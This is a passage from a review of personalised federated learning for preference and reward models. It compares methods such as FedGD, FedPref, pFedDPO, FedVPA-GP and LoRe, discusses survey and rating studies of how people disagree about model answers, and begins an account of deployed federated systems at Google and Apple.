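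The advantage over separate group models is less certain than the recovery. The lead of two percentage points is about 40 of the 2,000 test pairs, and each result comes from one training run. When Kim and colleagues trained for 400 rounds, the lead was only 0.3 points after ten steps, but 3 points after 80. The federated model also learned from all 40 clients' data, while each group model learned from ten clients' data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clients with opposite tastes can share a starting point, but weaker evidence that they benefit from sharing one.

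#### How averaging could keep the useful part

Kim and colleagues propose that a client has to learn both what distinguishes the replies and which kind it prefers. All clients need to recognise whether a text is elementary or PhD-level, so averaging reinforces that ability. Their preferences are opposed, so averaging cancels them. The resulting model can tell the replies apart but favours neither kind, and a few local training steps are enough to add a preference.

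A reward model with two parameters, s and u, shows how this can work. The elementary reply's score minus the PhD-level reply's score is s × u, where u is how sensitive the model is to the difference in level and s determines which reply scores higher. The server sends out s = 0 and u = 1. One client always prefers the elementary reply, another always prefers the PhD-level reply, and both use a learning rate of 1.

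| Local steps | Elementary client | PhD-level client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 0.50, u = 1.00 | s = −0.50, u = 1.00 | s = 0, u = 1.00 |
| 2 | s = 0.88, u = 1.19 | s = −0.88, u = 1.19 | s = 0, u = 1.19 |

After one step, the clients' updates cancel when averaged, leaving the model they started from. In the second step, each client already has a preference, so strengthening u helps both of them. Averaging after this step still leaves no preference, but the model responds more strongly to the difference. An ordinary adapter has a similar structure, since only one of its two matrices starts at zero.

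The example also predicts that the benefit depends on how far clients train before the server averages. Kim and colleagues found that the federated model's advantage over pooling grew as they raised the number of local steps from 1 to 30, and largely disappeared when they made the learning rate ten times smaller.

They also measured how much a client's gradient changes after one step. It changed about ten times less for the federated model than for the other two, so successive steps kept moving the model in the same direction. The score differences help explain this. On pairs it got wrong, the federated model scored the rejected reply higher by 2.3 on average, and the pooled model by 15.8. A difference of 15.8 means the model gives the client's actual choice a probability of about one in seven million.

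However, the pooled model was a weak baseline. Its average loss on the test pairs must have been at least about 7.8, while the best Bradley-Terry fit for evenly split labels has an average loss of 0.69. The pooled model may have memorised the training labels, because the numbers of prompts and clients imply that each pair went to only one client. Pooled training with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have provided a much better starting point.

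### When one side is larger

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes. The two groups that preferred elementary replies now had 15 clients each, and the two that preferred PhD-level replies had 5 each.

| Training | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, 200 rounds | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Federated averaging with group-balanced sampling, 200 rounds | 55.0% | 92.4% |
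| Separate model for each true group | 92.1% | 91.5% |

The ordinary federated model was nearly as good as a single shared model could be. Three quarters of the clients preferred elementary replies and half preferred humorous ones, so no single model could be right more than about 62.5 per cent of the time on average. But the ordinary federated model was a poor starting point for personalisation.

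Before fine-tuning, the model was right 98 per cent of the time for the large group that liked elementary, humorous replies, but only about 10 per cent of the time for the small group with the opposite tastes. Ten steps of fine-tuning hardly changed the average accuracy. After 80 steps, accuracy for the other three groups was still lower than for the large group.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to incomplete cancellation. With 30 clients pulling one way and 10 the other, each round leaves a net preference for the majority's side, which grows over many rounds. On pairs it got wrong, the model now scored the rejected reply higher by an average of 27. Most local updates pushed in the right direction, but only 2 per cent of the wrong answers became right within ten steps.

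This explanation fits the clients who preferred PhD-level replies, but it does not fully explain why the 15 who preferred elementary, serious replies also adapted slowly. That group was in the majority on difficulty, and clients were evenly split on humour, with 20 on each side. Yet the model had also come to favour humour, which may have been due to the random selection of five clients per round. A few repeated runs with different random selections would show whether the model comes to favour seriousness equally often.

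*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, the doctoral thesis of the study's lead author, uses the same simulated design and the same real annotators, so it is an earlier version of this work and not independent confirmation. In its unequal case, the groups have 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, arranged so that opinion is still split 20–20 on both difficulty and humour. The single federated model remained the best starting point in this case. The harm therefore seems to depend on how evenly clients are divided over each pair of replies, not on unequal group sizes alone.

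#### Sampling every group equally

The fix changes only which clients take part. Each round includes one client from each of the four groups, plus a fifth client chosen at random from all 40. This lowers the average share of participants who prefer elementary replies from 75 to 55 per cent. All four groups exceeded 90 per cent accuracy within ten steps.

If the groups are not known in advance, the server has to find them. FedGD, the full method of Kim and colleagues, uses the first half of training for this. The server clusters clients much as FedBiscuit does, by which of several trial models best fits each client's data, and then discards the trial models. It then trains one new reward model with balanced sampling, averaging the clients' models within each group and giving each group's average equal weight.

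FedGD found the true groups exactly when it used four trial models. With two, it separated clients only by their preference about difficulty, the only preference on which one side had a majority, yet accuracy after ten steps was still 91 per cent. The server may therefore need to find only the division that skews training.

Longer training also removed most of the harm. With 400 rounds of training, ordinary federated averaging reached 90.6 per cent after ten local steps, and FedGD reached 92.4 per cent. After 80 local steps, both were at about 94 per cent. In this experiment, imbalance delayed good personalisation for the average client but did not prevent it. The results by group cover only the 200-round version, so it is unclear whether the small groups caught up completely.

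#### Results for real annotators

Kim and colleagues also used data from 34 of the people who compared summaries of Reddit posts for the dataset used in FedBiscuit's tests. Nobody knows whether these 34 people fall into preference groups, or what those groups would be.

| Method | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After 240 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator alone | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| Pooled data | 58.1% | 61.0% |
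| FedBiscuit's clustered models | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| Federated averaging | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| FedGD | 60.6% | 64.4% |

Sharing clearly helped, since annotators who trained alone ended about ten points behind FedGD. The evidence that FedGD beats ordinary averaging is much weaker. Its 1.4-point lead amounts to 24 of 1,700 test pairs (50 per annotator), again from a single run. FedGD also led by 1.8 and 0.9 points with two larger models, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

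Personalisation itself added little. With Gemma-2B, fine-tuning the ordinary federated model raised its accuracy from 71.3 to 71.5 per cent. The annotators held consensus meetings, which may have left little disagreement for personal models to learn. The simulated clients, by contrast, have perfectly consistent and exactly opposite tastes. Most real groups of users probably fall between these extremes, and neither dataset shows how much personalisation would help them.

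### When fine-tuning makes a compromise worse

An earlier study found that fine-tuning an averaged model often harms the clients. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, studied simulated control tasks with several objectives, such as a submarine that should find valuable treasure but also travel a short distance. All clients have the same objectives f_1 to f_m but weight them differently, so client i maximises

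w_1 f_1 + … + w_m f_m,

with its own weights w. After federated averaging, each client trained locally for one last round. The table gives the average reward when the researchers drew the clients' weights uniformly at random. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Each client alone | Federated averaging | Averaging, then a local round | FedPref (better version) |
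|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 14.3 | 30.5 | 4.3 | **37.3** |
| Minecart | −2.5 | −3.2 | −5.4 | **−1.9** |
| Deep-sea treasure | −0.4 | −16.5 | −36.4 | **4.4** |
| Running robot | 2,440 | 2,234 | 2,902 | **3,105** |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 12.0 | **34.2** | 16.3 | 32.9 |

The local round lowered the average reward in every task except the running robot task. Across all three ways of drawing the weights, it lowered the average reward in 10 of 15 comparisons. The scores vary widely between runs, but some drops are large.

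Hartmann and colleagues suggest that averaging leads clients to a fragile compromise, too far from any client's own best solution for local training to reach it. The deep-sea results support this, because clients who trained alone throughout did far better than those who fine-tuned the compromise. Distance would explain why fine-tuning fails to help, but not fully why the scores fall. A client's last round also lacks the stabilising effect of averaging over 20 clients, which could matter in reinforcement learning, where a damaged policy then collects worse experience.

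The paper's own method, FedPref, gives each client a separate model. The server compares how the clients' models have changed and computes a weighted average for each client. Suppose the changes in two other clients' models have cosine similarities of 0 and −1 with the change in a given client's model. With the lowest permitted similarity threshold, the client's own model gets a weight of two thirds, the model with similarity 0 gets one third, and the model with similarity −1 gets zero. When a cluster of clients stops making progress, the server splits it in two. FedPref had the best average reward in 11 of the 15 comparisons. In the minecart task with widely spread preference weights, clients did best when they did not cooperate.

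#### Whether the settings explain the difference

Several differences between the settings favour fine-tuning in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Their clients learned from fixed labels, so every local step used correct information about the client's taste. The clients also needed the same features and disagreed only about which side to favour, whereas submarines with different priorities may need different routes and skills. Finally, the clients' opposite preferences cancelled out, leaving a nearly neutral reward model, but averaging different weights in a control task can produce a definite strategy that suits few clients.

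Fine-tuning can also harm reward models, so the type of task is not the whole explanation. For the real annotators, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by two points for FedBiscuit's models and by almost four for a variant with overlapping clusters. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time. A useful test would give simulated users of a language model different weights on the same objectives, such as brevity and detail, and measure whether fine-tuning the averaged model helps each user.

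### A private adapter on a shared base

Local fine-tuning adds the personal part at the end, whereas pFedDPO has clients train it alongside the shared part. In each round, the server sends the base model's weights to the selected clients. Each client adds its own adapter, trains both by DPO and returns only the change to the base. This keeps the adapter private but doesn't reduce communication, because the client still uploads an update for every weight in the base model. For one 768 by 768 matrix, that is 589,824 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the adapter.

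The adapter is meant to capture a client's unusual preferences before they influence the base model. In ordinary federated DPO, the gradient diversity κ² sets the error floor. Jiang and Sarkar prove a convergence bound in which a smaller quantity, κ_eff², can replace κ². κ_eff² measures how much the clients' gradients for the base model still differ once each client has the best possible adapter. The bound also includes a penalty for adapters that have not finished training. A larger adapter can capture more of the disagreement between clients but may take longer to train, so an intermediate size is best.

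The shared base can still favour the majority, even when every client has an adapter. In the one-parameter reward model, let reply A's advantage for client i be w + aᵢ, where w is shared and aᵢ is the client's private adapter. Seventy per cent of clients always prefer A and the rest prefer B. All values start at zero, and each client takes one step per round with a learning rate of 1. After ten rounds, the model assigns 93 per cent probability to the majority's choices and 88 per cent to the minority's. But w is 0.58, so for a new client whose adapter is still zero, the model assigns a 64 per cent probability to preferring A.

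Jiang and Sarkar's experiments, which are as small as Jiang's earlier ones, cannot show whether users benefit from personal models. Gradient diversity fell from about 1,500 to below 200, but they measured it only for pFedDPO and attribute part of the drop to general training progress. The clients' accuracies ended between about 75 and 85 per cent, similar to those under ordinary federated DPO. They also measured accuracy on the pairs the clients had trained on, where a private adapter could do well by memorising.

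### A vector inferred from a user's choices

FedVPA-GP personalises a model without fine-tuning it for each user. For every preference pair, a frozen language model turns the chosen and rejected replies into lists of numbers, and an encoder takes the difference between them. The encoder uses these differences to estimate a vector z of 32 numbers that describes the client's preferences, along with a measure of uncertainty. The server averages the encoder and the small networks that use z, so a new client can obtain a vector from its existing choices without any training.

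With few labels, such encoders tend to give every user nearly the same vector. Standard training penalises vectors that stray from a fixed bell curve, and this penalty can outweigh the evidence from a small dataset. Koo and colleagues replace the bell curve with a mixture of other clients' vectors. Each client learns privately how much weight to give the others, so it can draw on those with similar tastes. The server also clusters the vectors, and an extra loss pushes the clusters apart.

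This gives up some privacy. The mean and variance of each client's vector are only 256 bytes, but they are meant to summarise the client's preferences, and the server sends them to other clients. In the experiments, the server would learn from a successful clustering whether a client held helpfulness or harmlessness labels.

As in FedBis, the selector then labels new replies for the policy on the server, but both models also take z as input. The table compares the win rates of two personalised methods with FedBiscuit's, using Gemma-2B in the same tests. FedVPL is FedVPA-GP without the mixture or the extra loss.

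| Method | 10 clients: helpful / harmless | 100 clients: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 52% / 82% | 43% / 76% |
| FedVPL | 67% / 89% | 53% / 80% |
| FedVPA-GP | **73% / 96%** | **60% / 92%** |

In another test, the researchers trained on ten clients and inferred vectors for ten new ones. Win rates for the new clients were two to three points lower than for the original clients with FedVPA-GP, and seven to nine points lower with FedVPL.

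The comparison with FedBiscuit favors FedVPA-GP, which receives information about which aim a client has, while FedBiscuit has to use one policy for both. There were also only two types of client, and Koo and colleagues set the number of clusters to two. Real users may want different things on different topics, which would be harder to capture in a few clusters.

The published formula also does not fully explain the gains. The selector outputs a score for each option, "first reply" or "second reply", plus an adjustment f(z). Since f(z) depends on the user's vector and not on the replies, a fixed z shifts the odds towards the same position in every pair. This shift cannot turn a preference for helpful replies into one for harmless replies. The gains may come from parts of the system that the formula does not describe, or from vectors that vary from pair to pair.

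The size of each group still affected the results after personalisation. When the share of clients with helpfulness labels rose from 20 to 80 per cent, FedVPA-GP's win rate on helpfulness rose by 3.4 points and its win rate on harmlessness fell by 3.1. For FedBiscuit, the rise was 7.1 points and the fall was 8.0. The user vector therefore roughly halved the majority's influence in this test.

### Shared building blocks with personal weights

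LoRe needs even fewer personal parameters. It learns a small number of reward functions from all users, and each user's reward is a weighted average of them:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y).

Each user's weights on the reward functions are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a warm reply scores 3 and 0 on two reward functions, while a blunt reply scores 1 and 1. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the warm reply 2.7 and the blunt one 1.0. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives them 0.6 and 1.0, and so prefers the blunt reply. For a new user, Bose and colleagues keep the reward functions fixed and fit only the weights, which takes few labels. During training, they average the loss within each user first, so people with many labels do not count for more.

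The shared functions limit which preferences a user can have. If every function scores one reply above another, no weighted average of them can reverse that ranking, whatever the user's personal weights. A user whose rare taste isn't captured by any of the functions would be badly served however many labels they provided. The functions come from the users in the training data, so they are more likely to capture tastes that are common among those users.

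Liu and colleagues allow more variation. The correction to a user's reward model is BWᵢ, where all users share B and each has a personal Wᵢ. Entries of Wᵢ can be negative, so two users can move the model in opposite directions. But B determines the available directions, and at rank 4 each weight matrix has only four, so their theoretical guarantee includes an error that depends on how diverse the users are.

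On the Reddit summaries, the method predicted preferences with 74.7 per cent accuracy using an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.3 per cent for the best earlier method. With a six-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.9 and 66.1 per cent. As with FedGD, the gains on this dataset are small.

In a federated version of either method, the server would average the shared part (the reward functions or B), and each client's weights or Wᵢ would stay on their device. Clients with unusual tastes would then depend on the shared part still containing what they need after averaging.

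### Whom the starting point suits

With personalisation, the question of whose values the model encodes therefore applies to the part that remains shared. The shared part determines what a user gets before giving any feedback, how much feedback it takes to change that, and, with fixed building blocks, whether it can change at all. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with unequal groups, clients in the favoured group could use the model immediately, while those with the opposite tastes started with a model that was wrong nine times out of ten and had to correct it using their own labels and computing time.

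Balanced sampling lowered average accuracy before fine-tuning from 62 to 55 per cent, so on average the model was worse for people who never fine-tune. It also selects each client in a small group about two and a half times as often as one in a large group, so devices in small groups do more work. But users who do fine-tune could get good personal models after ten steps.

Giving groups equal weight is itself a voting rule. With groups of 15 and 5, each member of the smaller group has three times the influence of a member of the larger one. The result also depends on how the server divides users into groups, because a faction counted as two groups gets twice the weight. Kim and colleagues justify the rule by how quickly the average client can adapt. A designer who cared more about users who never fine-tune could reasonably weight every person equally instead.

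## What surveys and rating studies show about real disagreement

Researchers simulated most of the clients in the experiments so far. Surveys and rating studies show how much real people disagree about a model's answers, and whether a model changes when different people supply the ratings.

### Whose opinions models reflected

In 2023, two teams compared language models' answers to survey questions with the public's. One paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al.), introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. It compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, for the whole US public and for 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Asking a model to answer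 as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and one of them often put nearly all its probability on a single answer. Tuning can concentrate a model's answers in this way when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, though the comparison did not isolate the cause.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on international surveys similar to those used for the country clients in APPA. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers became more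 like those of people there but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

Those models are now several generations old. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent study, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which the preferences of 21 models still varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. That result does not show which people the models most resemble.

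### The same responses rated by 1,095 people

Ali and colleagues also collected their own ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness (whether the model recognises the user's feelings) and sensitivity (whether the response is thoughtful and open). This produced 27,375 ratings. All participants rated responses from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between groups should reflect the raters and not the topics they asked about.

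The responses were more provocative than ordinary chatbot answers. The extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), explains that they came from a model without safety training. The researchers told the model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, or as an empathetic person. People may disagree less about everyday answers.

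On average, three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in 85 per cent of cases. This figure counts the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement, and three people choosing at random would differ 96 per cent of the time. Raters who found a response emotionally aware also called it toxic 21 per cent of the time and stereotypically biased 34 per cent of the time. A preference pair has only one label, so it cannot record a mixed judgement like that.

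#### Differences between groups

Ali and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. These are the significant differences they report:

| Group | Compared with | Dimension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
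| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

A casual reader would probably overestimate the differences from these percentages. This type of regression estimates odds, so a figure of −18 per cent most likely means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. If half of the women rated a response above some level of toxicity, about 45 per cent of otherwise similar men would do so. The largest difference in the table, 58 per cent, would raise 50 per cent to 61 per cent.

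#### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether such differences carry over into a model by training separate adapters on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts in 85 per cent of cases.

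The choice of raters changed the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. The effects were specific to the dimension the raters judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

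A higher score does not mean that a model serves its raters better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by one standard, which may be closer to one group's than to the other's. Black participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, so the two groups may have different ideas of what an emotionally aware answer is. Black and White participants would have to compare both models' answers to show whom each model suits.

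The samples were also small, with 138 Black participants who gave at most 690 ratings on each dimension. Repeating the training on seven models shows that the effect does not depend on one model, but all seven learned from the same people. Training on two random halves of one group would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

#### Raters compared with technical choices

Ali and colleagues ran three further experiments on the same ratings. One reduced the five-point scale to three or two points. Another tried different ways of handling disagreement between raters, such as keeping every rating or taking a majority vote. The last compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average.

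| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity (points) | Difference in emotional awareness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' gender | Women or men | 3.5 | – |
| Raters' politics | Liberals or conservatives | – | 4.9 |
| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black | – | 4.6 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 4.4 | – |
| Disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | 8.4 | – |
| Disagreement | All ratings or unanimous ones only | 20.3 | – |
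| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 13.9 | 5.5 |

For toxicity, the training method and the way the researchers handled disagreement mattered much more than the raters' gender. For emotional awareness, replacing liberal raters with conservative ones changed the model nearly as much as replacing DPO with GRPO. Choosing a scale or a training method for purely technical reasons can therefore change a model's behaviour as much as choosing different raters.

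The disagreement experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Ali and colleagues draw. They report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did (24.2 points against 15.8), and conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But keeping every rating also provides about three times as much data as keeping one per response. Restricting the data to unanimous ratings would leave only about 260 responses, which could explain why that method reduced toxicity by only 3.9 points.

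Averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping all the individual ratings, even though an average doesn't preserve who disagreed or how. Using one person's rating per response, with the same number of responses, reduced it by only 14.6 points. Averaging probably did better than a single rating because it reduces noise. These results are a good reason not to throw ratings away, but they don't show that the model learned to respect minority views.

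### What people disagreed about in open conversation

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) let participants choose their own prompts, whereas Ali and colleagues chose the prompts themselves. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, and included samples meant to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI model, then held up to six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community.

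Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so some people wanted it a great deal and others hardly at all. Systems that adapt a model to each user's values are built on the assumption that users want this, which was not true of many of these participants.

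#### Different topics and different tastes

Some of the variation came from what people chose to discuss. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11 per cent of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

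But people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with nearly the same meaning, and 84 per cent of these groups were at least as demographically diverse as a random sample. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Participants still preferred different answers to the same question, which is evidence of real differences in preference.

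The models' ranking also varied with participants' location. Llama-7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven places among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places among those in the United States. Some of these changes may be noise, because the ranking of the top ten models varied a great deal when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones.

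#### Who chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a few people choose one model for everyone. They drew samples of 10 to 100 participants, selected the model each sample rated highest, and measured how well it suited the rest of the population. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. When only men chose, the chosen model tended to be worse for everyone else.

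In the US data, letting 100 White people choose appeared to produce better results for the population as a whole than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but non-White participants were worse off. Judging a server's choice of clients by the average satisfaction of all users could therefore miss harm to a minority.

In the US sample, the most popular model was chosen only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Kirk and colleagues conclude that one model should not be expected to satisfy a whole population. But the figure reflects more than disagreement between people, because one person may prefer different models for different questions or rate the same answer differently on another day.

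### Differences between groups and within them

Demographic groups can differ on average even when the members of each group disagree widely. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, α was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Disagreement within each group was therefore 56 to 67 per cent of the level expected by chance.

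The percentages converted from odds earlier show roughly how little we can infer about one person from a group label. If 50 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men call a response toxic, gender accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variance in that yes-or-no judgement, assuming equal numbers of each. With shares of 50 and 61 per cent, the largest difference in the study, group membership accounts for 1.3 per cent. The remaining variance includes lasting differences between individuals, carelessness and changes of mind.

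Small differences of this kind can still change a model, as the separately trained adapters show. Training averages over many raters, so individual quirks tend to cancel out, while differences shared by a whole group remain. A group label can therefore matter to the design of a shared model even when it is a poor guide to what one user wants.

#### A country as one client

If each client is a country, the server can respond to differences between countries but not within them. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60 per cent of people in one and 40 per cent in the other prefer warm replies, while the rest prefer blunt ones. One shared style would suit half of the people, and a separate style for each person could suit everyone, provided their tastes are stable. A separate style for each country would suit 60 per cent, a gain of only 10 percentage points out of a possible 50.

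A minority spread across all countries can disappear completely. If 70 per cent of people in every country prefer warm replies and each country returns the majority's label, the server receives unanimous support for warmth. Giving more weight to the worst-served country does not help, because all countries give the same answer. If each client were an individual, the disagreement of the other 30 per cent would be visible at the server. A country client that returned its full distribution of opinion, as the survey predictors behind APPA are meant to do, would also reveal the split, but it would not show which people are on each side.

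The rating studies do not show how much disagreement lies between countries. Ali and colleagues included country in their regression, but their table of significant predictors lists only gender, age, politics and ethnicity. PRISM has participants from many countries but only a few from most countries, and all participants spoke English. A study could measure disagreement between countries by predicting each person's next choice from everyone's past choices, then from those of people in the same country, and finally from the person's own. The gain in accuracy at the second step would show how much a country client captures, and the gain at the third would show how much it misses.

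Pooling people by country has an advantage when each person supplies little data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a new analysis of PRISM, found stable differences between individuals, but information about the person improved predictions of which of two responses they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model trained on everyone's data improved them by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of only six conversations, which may be too few to learn an individual's taste. Personal weights helped predict how high people's ratings were, but not how they ranked the responses. Some people give higher ratings in general, so a server that treats a high rating as a strong preference would get their preferences wrong.

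### Whether users need personal weights

Other evidence suggests that knowing the user can help a great deal. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Zervas (2026) tested routers that choose among responses from several models. He compared them with always using the model with the highest average utility across users, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. A router that used only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54 per cent. One that also used the user's preferences reached 65 per cent, so 11 of the 15 points gained came from knowing the user.

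Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as the personalised router, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Prompting also takes less compute, because the router needs several models to write an answer before it can choose one. The router did worse when it had to pick a model before seeing the responses.

Zervas predicted the routers' win rates from estimates of users' preferences rather than measuring them from users' choices between the final answers. Suppose a user has no real preference between two replies, but the estimate gives one of them a 70 per cent chance of winning. A router that relies on the same estimate would choose that reply and be credited with a 70 per cent win rate, although the user would pick it only half the time. This could be one reason why the gain looks so much larger than the 0.13 points in the analysis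 of PRISM, which tested predictions against people's actual choices.

If the result holds up, many users may not need a personal adapter. A few sentences about what they want would require no training and would work from the first conversation, and users could read and correct them. Text can also contain more information than a choice. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews of books and other products. Without further training, it predicted their choices about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. The study tested shopping rather than conversation, though, and people who write reviews have already put their tastes into words.

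#### What a written preference can miss

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's general priorities predicted little about how much they rewarded longer or shorter answers, while their specific requests predicted more. A system may therefore learn more by asking "How long should answers be?" than by asking how much someone values conciseness.

Training may also improve personalization beyond what a prompt can achieve. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, described each user by the importance they give to a standard set of basic human values. Including only the values relevant to each question in the prompt worked better than including the full profile or the user's demographic details, which again suggests that group labels are less useful than information about the individual. The best results came from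 combining the selected values with an adapter trained by DPO, or with activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it writes. The benefit varied with the user's values.

People may not notice these gains. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, human judges rated personalised responses no better than generic ones, although AI judges widely rated them better. Much of the evidence for personalised federated models also comes from AI judges or simulated users.

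Written preferences also pose a privacy problem. If the model runs on a server, the user's description of their preferences is sent with every request, whereas a client that runs the model itself can keep both the text and any adapter private. A written preference also works only as far as the shared model can and will follow it, which depends on how everyone's data shaped that model. A fair test of a personal adapter would compare it with the same shared model given the user's preferences in words, and let those users choose between the answers.

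## What deployed federated systems show about who takes part

Google and Apple have run federated learning on their customers' phones for years, mostly to train small models for keyboards, speech recognition and suggestions. Experience with these systems shows whose data contributes to training in practice.

### What Google and Apple have deployed

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system behind it, which then handled about 10 million active devices a day. A next-word model with 1.4 million parameters trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's first suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for an older statistical model.

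Another Gboard model learned from clicks, which are closer to preferences. When someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's", the keyboard may offer to search for the restaurant. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) trained the model to predict whether the user would click on such a suggestion, so that Gboard could hide the less useful ones. A click is weaker evidence than a preference pair, because the user sees one suggestion instead of comparing two and may ignore a good one when in a hurry.

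*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, which often tunes a few settings instead of a whole network. For news in the Stocks app, each phone tried random settings, such as how quickly an article's score fades with age, and reported how well they predicted which headlines the user had tapped. The server then narrowed the range and repeated the test. The final settings raised daily article views by about 2 per cent.

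More recently, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model for selecting apps that was trained partly on real devices. There is less evidence about Apple's current products. Apple (2026) lists federated learning among the topics of a research workshop but names no product that uses it. An undated Apple job advertisement, *Senior machine learning platform engineer, Evaluation & Privacy*, mentions private federated learning across millions of devices.

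None of these publications reports using federated learning to tune a general assistant to users' preferences. Developers have typically trained assistants on comparisons they hold centrally, such as those made by OpenAI's 40 contractors, and users can state their own preferences in the prompt. The keyboard models are also far smaller than those behind assistants. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes training the large language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature on synthetic data, while smaller models learn from users through federated learning.

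### Gboard's current system

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system that Google now uses to train Gboard models. Phones used to train the models themselves and upload their updates. They now encrypt the training data and upload it to Google's servers, where only trusted execution environments can decrypt it. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. Each upload specifies which programs may read it, and Google publishes those programs in a public log.

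The raw data therefore leave the phone, but Google cannot read them as long as the hardware protection works. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware like this has known security limitations.

The change greatly increased the number of phones that contribute. In the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days that a Japanese language model trained.

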